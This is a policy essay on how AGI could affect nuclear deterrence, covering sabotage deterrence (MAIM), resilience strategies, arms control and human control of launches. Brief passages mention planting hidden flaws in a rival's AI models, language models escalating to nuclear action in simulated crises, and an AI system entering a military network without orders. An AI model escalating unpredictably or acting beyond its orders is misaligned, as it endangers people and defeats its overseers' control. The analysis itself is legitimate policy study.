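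Extra warheads restore stability only if they are hard to destroy and do not threaten the rival's own deterrent. Geist and Lohn describe Russia's Sarmat missile as a poor choice on both counts. Its large size and multiple warheads make it well suited to striking first, and its silo would probably not survive an attack without active defences.

Launch on warning is a quick and cheap way to protect silo-based missiles, but it makes a false alarm much more dangerous. If a serious false alarm reached a country's leaders once every five years, and each time there was a 1% chance that they would believe it and launch, the chance of an accidental war over 50 years would be almost 10%. A state that plans to wait for actual explosions before launching avoids most of this risk. Geist and Lohn report that Russia had earlier relied on mobile missiles for its security, but came to rely more on launching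 under attack because it worried about whether those missiles would survive.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling argued for forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first warning. Submarines, decoys and tunnels fit this description better than a faster launch procedure because they let leaders wait.

Delegating launch authority guards against an enemy killing or isolating the people who can order a launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might delegate more authority if it feared that AI-guided drones could assassinate its leaders. As with any such delegation, this would raise the risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch.

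Goldstein and Salib also describe a system that would launch automatically unless someone sent it a coded cancellation at regular intervals. An attack on communications would trigger retaliation, but so could a lost code, a software fault or an unrelated cyberattack, which probably makes this the most dangerous response.

Hidden weapons may let a state wait before retaliating, which helps stability. However, they deter only if the rival believes they exist, and proving that they exist may help the rival find them. The rival also has to plan for weapons it cannot count. Unusual weapons can also be misunderstood. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably intended Poseidon, its underwater drone, as a last means of retaliation, but Western observers took it for a doomsday weapon.

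A state could also sabotage its rival's AI projects, and some analysts want states to declare this as a policy. Successful sabotage would give the state more time without changing its own nuclear forces, so it need not make an accidental launch more likely. The danger is in how the victim reacts, because it may not know how far the attack will go. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect spies to copy leading models, which would reduce the rival's lead without damaging anything. They write that AI companies generally reach only the second or third level of a five-level security scale, and that only the top level is meant to stop the most capable states.

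### Does confidence make states more careful?

Which of these responses a state chooses may depend on how safe it already feels. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz links confidence in a second strike to caution with AI. He suggests that Russia, North Korea and Pakistan may find automation more tempting than the United States does. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons could be an example, since Russia regards its conventional forces as weaker than America's and so may depend more on nuclear weapons.

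AI could also affect nuclear forces indirectly by speeding up conventional war. A government that feared losing within hours might adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance, even if nobody had attacked its nuclear forces.

Horowitz thinks the danger may be greatest while people overestimate a new technology. He cites an experiment in which people monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. They did worse than people without the aid, because they missed events it did not flag and followed its advice even when better information contradicted it. An AI warning system might be especially prone to unexpected errors, since developers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks.

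Confidence in AI can also be too low. Horowitz points out that software able to recognise a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think and might help them identify a false alarm. Militaries want to control their weapons and usually test new systems carefully.

Horowitz's link between confidence and caution is plausible, but one of the best-known historical examples offers mixed evidence for it. The Soviet Union had one of the world's largest arsenals and still built Perimeter, a partly automated retaliation system, because it feared an attack on its leaders. Its decision depended on its confidence that it could retaliate, which a large arsenal did not guarantee. Fear pushed Soviet planners towards automation, but they rejected a fully automatic version and kept human control.

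### What winning an AGI race would be worth

Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear deterrence, more than AGI itself, determines the stakes of an AGI race. The winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives. But if AGI threatens deterrence, other nuclear states will take desperate measures to preserve their ability to retaliate, which makes the race dangerous for everyone.

These two outcomes leave out an important middle case, in which deterrence still works but leaders have begun to doubt it. The winner would then gain little power over its rivals, but might still face automatic launch systems and forces on high alert.

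Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how much the value of winning affects the decision to race. They describe the reasoning of people who favour racing with a simple game, in which higher numbers are better:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4 | 2 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both would race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the 2 to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war. This makes a race look worse, but racing is still each state's better choice, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if the other races and 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back.

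The result changes if deterrence holds and the winner cannot dominate the loser. If racing alone were worth only 2.5, a state that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, so each state would need some assurance that the other would hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise doubt that winning would bring domination, and argue that states can influence whether their rivals race. A secure deterrent could therefore make restraint in AI easier by reducing both the gains from winning and the fear of losing.

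### Uncertainty about who is stronger

Governments cannot use satellites to measure the quality of an AI model as they can to count missile silos. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead.

Disagreement about who would win is another of Fearon's explanations for war. One state might think it has a 70% chance of winning while its rival puts its own chance at 60%. If war would cost each of them 10% of what is at stake, the first would accept no less than 60% in negotiations and the second no less than 50%. These demands add up to 110%, so no settlement could satisfy both. If the two states agreed on the odds, their minimum demands would add up to only 80%, so a settlement would be possible.

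Secret cyberattacks could make the misjudgement worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing an enemy had already compromised its systems. The attacker could not easily correct the mistake, because revealing its access would let the victim shut it out.

A secure second strike limits the damage from misjudging a rival's AI, because the state still knows that the rival could not escape retaliation. The danger is greatest when a state is unsure about both its rival's AI and whether its own deterrent would survive.

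### Soviet reactions to the Strategic Defense Initiative

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) shows how a state can react to a threat that does not yet exist. President Reagan announced the programme in 1983 and hoped it would make nuclear missiles useless. The United States never deployed the shield he described, but the prospect of one affected arms control. When Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik in October 1986, they came close to agreeing on deep nuclear cuts, but the talks collapsed over Gorbachev's demand that the United States confine SDI research to the laboratory.

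This supports Geist and Lohn's view that a weapon can cause instability even if it never works, and they cite missile defence as a historical case. But the Soviet Union did not start a preventive war. Its deterrent still worked, and it had years to respond to any defence the United States might build. In December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles, although SDI research continued.

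Perimeter is weaker evidence of a reaction to SDI than its entry into service in the mid-1980s suggests. Work on it began in the 1970s, so SDI cannot have been the original reason for building it.

### Explanations of China's build-up

China may be expanding its nuclear forces because it fears losing its deterrent. The United States would have to use more warheads to destroy more silos, more missiles could overwhelm American defences, and early-warning satellites would help China launch before an attack landed. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that both Russia and China seemed to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. Some of the American work on tracking technology was aimed at smaller nuclear powers, but Moscow and Beijing feared that it could later threaten them.

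Other explanations fit the same evidence. China may want the status of a nuclear superpower, or enough weapons to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. Perry World House writes that a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, only the third since the 1980s, highlighted continuing uncertainty about China's motives.

China's nuclear build-up would probably have begun without concern about AI. Researchers found the new silo fields in satellite images in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared and well before governments began to discuss AGI as a military threat. Concern about AI may have influenced later decisions about the build-up.

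### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules. Perry World House names two main obstacles to extending it before it expired in February 2026, neither of them about AI: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American concern that the existing arsenal was too small given China's build-up.

Insecurity can spread among three nuclear rivals. If China adds weapons to protect itself from the United States, Washington may decide it needs more to deter China and Russia together. Russia would then have to consider a larger American force, even though China's buildup prompted the increase.

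The United States and Russia had already lost some knowledge of each other's forces before New START expired, because inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Satellites still show silos and submarines in port, but not how many warheads each missile carries. With no legal limit, planners on both sides have to consider that the other might load stored warheads onto its missiles.

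Governments have mostly responded to rising nuclear risks by strengthening their own forces. Perry World House points to America's Golden Dome programme and to President Macron's announcement in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal. A review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement that May. These events are consistent with the theory that insecure states build more weapons, but they do not show that AI caused the insecurity.

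### What officials say and what analysts infer

Officials have said openly that AI will matter for national power. In 2017 President Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) suggests that other powers were thinking similarly. In 2026 President Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In these statements, neither president claimed that AI would enable a state to disarm a nuclear rival.

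Official statements about nuclear weapons have been more cautious. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on the new B-21. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of an algorithm deciding to launch, but have not formally committed to ruling it out.

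The claim that states already fear AI-enabled disarmament is mostly an inference. Geist and Lohn infer this partly from debates among Russian military analysts, who tend to assume that American technology is a serious threat. These debates show that the idea is familiar in Russia, but not that it determines what the government builds.

Analysts also disagree about whether China is racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously acting in public as if it were, and they report the view that people connected with the United States created most of the talk of a race. They think this talk could still push China into one. The United States has also behaved inconsistently, allowing Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China.

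Governments have reasons to hide what they believe. A state that feared losing its deterrent might keep quiet to avoid inviting threats, while a military that wanted more money might exaggerate the danger. What states build is often better evidence of their beliefs than what they say, but a new silo or warning satellite usually has possible explanations other than AI.

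## Proposals for limiting the danger

Most proposals are meant either to stop any state from gaining a decisive lead in AI or to make such a lead less useful against nuclear forces. Others would limit what people can do with AI models.

### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate its rivals through AI, the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the threat of sabotage would discourage the state from trying. The aim is to prevent any state from gaining a lead that could undermine nuclear deterrence.

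The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat that a project will be disabled before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It argues that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged the project, because the risk of losing it is a deterrent either way.

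A state worried about a rival's AI projects would begin by spying on them, then secretly interfere with the training of new models, then openly attack data centres, at first through computer networks and finally with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss these steps in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also propose inspections and off-switches that rivals would control jointly.

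Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives rough odds for each, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60%).
- If so, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

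Multiplying these odds gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would hold back American AI in this way. The odds are guesses, but all three claims must be true, so even if each were 80% likely, the chance would be only about 51%.

### Detecting a bid for dominance

MAIM requires a state to recognise a dangerous project in time. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Suppose one rival project in ten is dangerous, and spies raise the alarm over 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, they would raise nine correct alarms and nine false ones, so if each alarm led to an attack, half the attacks would hit harmless projects.

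Knowing what a rival has built might not be enough either. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis exercise whose participants wanted a quick way to judge whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that the inspections they propose would give states better information. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. That could work, but the threat would have to come before the inspections, so states would have the worst information during the most dangerous period.

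### Red lines and dispersed computing

Deterrence is easier when each side knows what would provoke the other. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that AI systems carry out entirely on their own. But AI companies automate their research gradually, and Delaney notes that a state could expand its projects in small steps, each too small to provoke an attack.

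Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not need a precise threshold, because vague threats can still deter. Nobody has announced how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would lead to nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tried to find out. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a government might not know that its own companies had crossed a rival's red line.

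Sabotage also requires targets that can be damaged. The largest AI projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres whose size and heat make them hard to hide underground. But Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that expected attacks could also spread its training across many sites or move some of it into hardened ones. Delaney answers that this would be slow and expensive, which might give the other side a chance to catch up.

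He also suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so. This may be the most useful form of sabotage for protecting a nuclear deterrent, because even a modest suspicion of tampering would deny a leader the near-certainty that a disarming strike requires. Pimpale warns that sabotage must come early, because a state with a large enough lead will already have trained the AI it needs. Doubts about whether a rival had corrupted those models could last beyond that point.

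### Could sabotage start the war it is meant to prevent?

In an earlier response to MAIM, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that a state has little reason to give in, because stopping its own AI programme would leave it about as badly off as having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the state continues, because threats tied to the most dangerous methods would push it towards safer ones, and defending against sabotage would use up money and time.

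Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas the superpowers avoided war during the Cold War because neither could strike first without suffering retaliation. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja consider this danger unavoidable, because states will want to attack a project that threatens their survival whether or not the rules are written down.

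The disagreement therefore depends on how much a lead in AI would threaten a nuclear state. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon concludes that if AGI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, there is less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from getting AGI first. In that case, a nuclear state that bombed a rival's data centre would risk nuclear war to prevent a threat its missiles already protected it from.

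### The Rideout strategy

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI. It would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. It addresses the risks of a preventive attack on American AI and of aggression by an adversary emboldened by new weapons.

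In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists ways to protect an AI industry, including active defences, concealment, hardened buildings and spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. These measures would give an attacker less reason to attack, because it would expect to achieve little. They would also help after an accident or a natural disaster.

The difficulty with most of these defences is that a state has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected. Private companies may also refuse to duplicate expensive equipment or accept security rules that slow them down. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience can be an advantage in itself, because countries compete over what they gain from AI minus what they lose to accidents, misuse and disruption. This is a good reply if the competition lasts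 for decades, but it would not reassure a government that expected to win or lose everything within two years.

| | MAIM | Rideout |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Stop a bid for dominance | Withstand whatever AI brings |
| Data centres | Open to inspection and sabotage | Protected and duplicated |
| Most important requirement | Accurate warning of a dangerous project | Years of investment |
| Likeliest way to fail | A false alarm leads to war | A rival advances too fast to counter |

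The two strategies conflict over data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection as evidence of a bid for dominance, while Frelinger and Mueller treat resilience as a way to prevent war. Mueller acknowledges in his chapter that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". He thinks protective measures are still attractive because most of them give a state little power to attack. Protecting a data centre does give a state little such power, but a rival would worry about what the AI inside might design.

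Rideout fits the evidence on weapons development better, because a threatened state would probably have years to improve its nuclear forces without attacking anyone. MAIM makes more sense if superintelligence could produce decisive weapons within months.

Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that neither would trust such a promise on its own, but thinks it would be a starting point. Mueller also recommends a much easier measure, which is for the leading state to avoid exaggerating AGI's military potential. The US government could do this immediately, although AI companies have reasons to exaggerate when seeking investors.

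### Making retaliatory forces harder to destroy

A threatened state could instead protect its nuclear forces directly, with quieter submarines, more tunnels or better decoys. This would make a rival's lead in AI less frightening without requiring the rival's consent. Such protection mainly requires money, and Pimpale expects a state with weaker AI to spend more on each new silo than its rival spends to defeat that silo.

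His objection applies mainly to adding weapons one at a time. A state needs to protect only enough missiles to keep the damage from retaliation unacceptable to an attacker. Some protective measures are also cheap, such as moving launchers when no satellite is overhead.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the longer-term objection that a nuclear arsenal gives a state without a comparable AI industry only temporary protection. But even ten extra years would be valuable if the state used them to build up its own AI or negotiate an agreement.

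### Restraint in tracking and missile defence

States could also agree not to threaten each other's deterrents. A navy could promise not to follow its rival's missile submarines, for example, which would reduce the rival's fear of losing them all at once. But the submarines that hunt missile submarines also hunt other ships, and a rival that detected no pursuers could not tell whether the navy was keeping its promise or had become better at hiding.

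A promise to keep submarine hunters out of a particular sea would be easier to check, because the state defending that sea would sometimes catch intruders. The US Navy would probably object that it needs to enter those waters in a war to attack submarines that threaten its own ships. The two sides could limit the promise to peacetime, but it would then lapse when the danger of a first strike was greatest.

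Interceptors in space are easier to limit because other countries can count objects in orbit. An American Physical Society panel estimated that defending against a single North Korean solid-fuel missile would take at least 1,600 interceptors, so a limit of 2,000 could allow some defence against one missile from a small nuclear state, but not against a large salvo.

Radar satellites are harder to limit by number because a constellation that tracks missile launchers can also monitor ships and floods, and commercial companies own many of the satellites. The parties would have to agree to limits on what a satellite could do, such as how often it could observe the same road, and find a way to check its software.

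The effectiveness of any limit on numbers also depends on how fast a state could exceed it. If automated factories could build 10,000 interceptors in six months, a rival that needed three years to respond would get little protection from a limit of 2,000. The parties might have to restrict factories and rocket launches as well.

### Would the leading state sign?

Pimpale considers a treaty capping satellites, interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. He thinks the main obstacle is that the leading state would have "no incentive" to join, since only the weaker side would benefit. In his view, arms control has worked only when both sides made similar sacrifices.

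Countries sometimes sign arms treaties that require them to give up more weapons than the other side. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. But the Soviet Union also gained something important, the removal of American missiles that could reach its territory within minutes.

A leading state could gain a similar benefit from a treaty, because its rival would feel less need to be ready to launch at the first warning. Pimpale expects threatened states to rely more on launch on warning, which would leave them less time to decide, and any mistaken launch would be aimed at the leading state.

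If a rival on high alert had one serious false alarm every five years, each with a 1% chance of causing a mistaken launch, the risk of accidental war over ten years would be about 2%. If the leader would lose five times as much in such a war as it hoped to gain from its advantage, removing the risk would be worth about 10% of that gain. A treaty that prevented the high alert would therefore be worthwhile if the leader gave up less than that by signing.

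A government that expected its advantage to bring complete dominance would still refuse an agreement. But it would have to be very confident, since an advantage it never dared to use would be worth little. States may also find it easier to agree before anyone knows who will be ahead in the 2030s.

### What inspectors can and cannot count

A treaty on AI could start with computing power, because chips are physical objects and large data centres use a lot of electricity. If inspectors know how many chips a data centre has and how long the chips have run, they can calculate the largest model it could have trained. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% of their capacity.

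That figure does not show what the computing was for. The same chips could train a model to design medicines or to recognise missile launchers, and a company could use one model for both. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a military might run one at a much smaller site.

A fixed limit would also become less effective over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, the same number of chips would do 100 times as much research after two years, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit.

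Inspectors can rely more on physical measurements for nuclear weapons than for AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although the 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Researchers have no comparable way to measure what an AI model might do. They are developing methods to work out how neural networks reach their answers, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods are not yet mature enough to convince experts on all sides.

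Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because civilian and military AI are so similar and so closely connected that proper inspections would expose a state's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring separate hardware or a digital watermark. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and other valuable markets.

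A state planning to cheat would leave out the watermark. The cartel could make this harder by controlling the supply of advanced chips, but its members would include the states most able to make or buy chips without its help. The proposal seems more useful for keeping honest states from misreading each other than for catching cheats.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures, in which states share information without accepting limits. Others object that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. Perry World House replies that the relevant pace is that of military adoption, which is slow enough for an agreement to remain useful for years. It also thinks private companies' involvement helps, because their testing methods are already partly public and negotiators could refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

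### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest agreement so far between the United States and China on AI and nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes it as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.

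The statement is not a treaty and includes no inspections. It also leaves states free to use AI for detecting attacks, choosing targets and advising leaders. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) argues that human control is necessary but insufficient, because a commander with little time may simply choose from a software-generated list of options.

Experiments with language models give some reason to keep AI away from such decisions. Fujimoto and Benz describe one in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate at first, and most of them chose violent or nuclear action in rare cases. These were older models in a game, so the results are weak evidence of how a military system would behave, but they show that a model can escalate in ways that are hard to predict.

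Kimball proposes a formal commitment to human control, regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. He also wants technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. No state would let a rival inspect its command system closely enough to confirm that the barriers worked. But a state that installed them would be safer from its own software's mistakes even if its rival cheated, which makes firebreaks easier to adopt than a limit on weapons.

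Kimball also calls on nuclear states to stop planning for immediate retaliation. This would do more to prevent an accidental war than a promise about AI alone, since people can also believe a false alarm. A state that depends on silo-based missiles would need to make its other forces more secure first.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Kimball urged them to begin high-level talks on nuclear risks and military AI. Axios reported that on 25 September, after the summit, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. As of early October, the next exchange is due by November.

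So far, the two governments have agreed to talk but not to limit any weapon. A channel for reporting incidents could still help in a crisis. If an AI system broke into a military network without orders, its government could say so before the victim mistook the intrusion for the start of an attack. The victim might not believe this, since a government caught spying could make the same excuse. The channel would be more useful if the two sides agreed in advance what evidence they would exchange.

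### Government tests and stolen models

States can also try to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other governments. Government testers can help, as NNSA's weapons experts did with Anthropic's nuclear misuse classifier. But the developer still has to fix any danger the testers find, and it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Safeguards also fail if someone steals the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run it on their own computers without the company's filters. Stronger security would make theft harder for criminals and foreign states, but the highest level of protection is expensive and slows researchers down.

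Strong security at AI companies could also undermine MAIM. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might want companies to stop short of the highest security level, so that rivals could see what they were doing and sabotage it without missiles. He adds that a state able to steal its rival's best models may never fall far behind. Companies can reduce the conflict between security and MAIM by protecting their models' weights while letting inspectors see how much computing power a project uses. That would keep out most thieves, but a rival would have to trust the inspections instead of its own spies.

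### Company rules on weapons work

The largest AI companies have relaxed their rules on military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, although it still prohibited using its services to develop weapons. Later that year, it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American arms company, on defences against drones. After its employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025.

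Anthropic's general policy prohibits weapons development, but in June 2024 the company said it could make exceptions to some of its rules for selected government agencies. It later released versions of Claude for national security work. Companies that do this work argue that democratic governments need the best AI to defend themselves. Critics reply that these companies gave up their rules just as large contracts became available.

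A dispute in early 2026 tested how far a company could restrict a military customer. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that move in court. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks and said it included similar limits.

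Anthropic showed that a company can refuse to allow some military uses of its AI, but also that the government can punish it and find another supplier. Its two restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, would not have protected a rival's nuclear deterrent. Analysts could still have used Claude to search satellite images of foreign territory for mobile missile launchers, as long as people chose the targets.

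Rules against misuse are designed for cases where the company, the government and the public all want to stop the same people. Companies block users, report them or have the model refuse to answer, and the government supports this because it does not want terrorists to have nuclear weapons. But a government that lawfully owns nuclear weapons also authorises some people to design them. NNSA both helps to test Claude for nuclear misuse and oversees Los Alamos, where weapons scientists can use an OpenAI model on a classified computer. OpenAI cannot monitor that work as it monitors ordinary users.

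An AI company could write stricter limits into its government contracts, but it would have trouble checking whether secret work followed them, and the government could turn to a competitor or train its own model. Only a country's own laws or an agreement with its rivals could reliably stop its military from using AI to threaten another state's deterrent.
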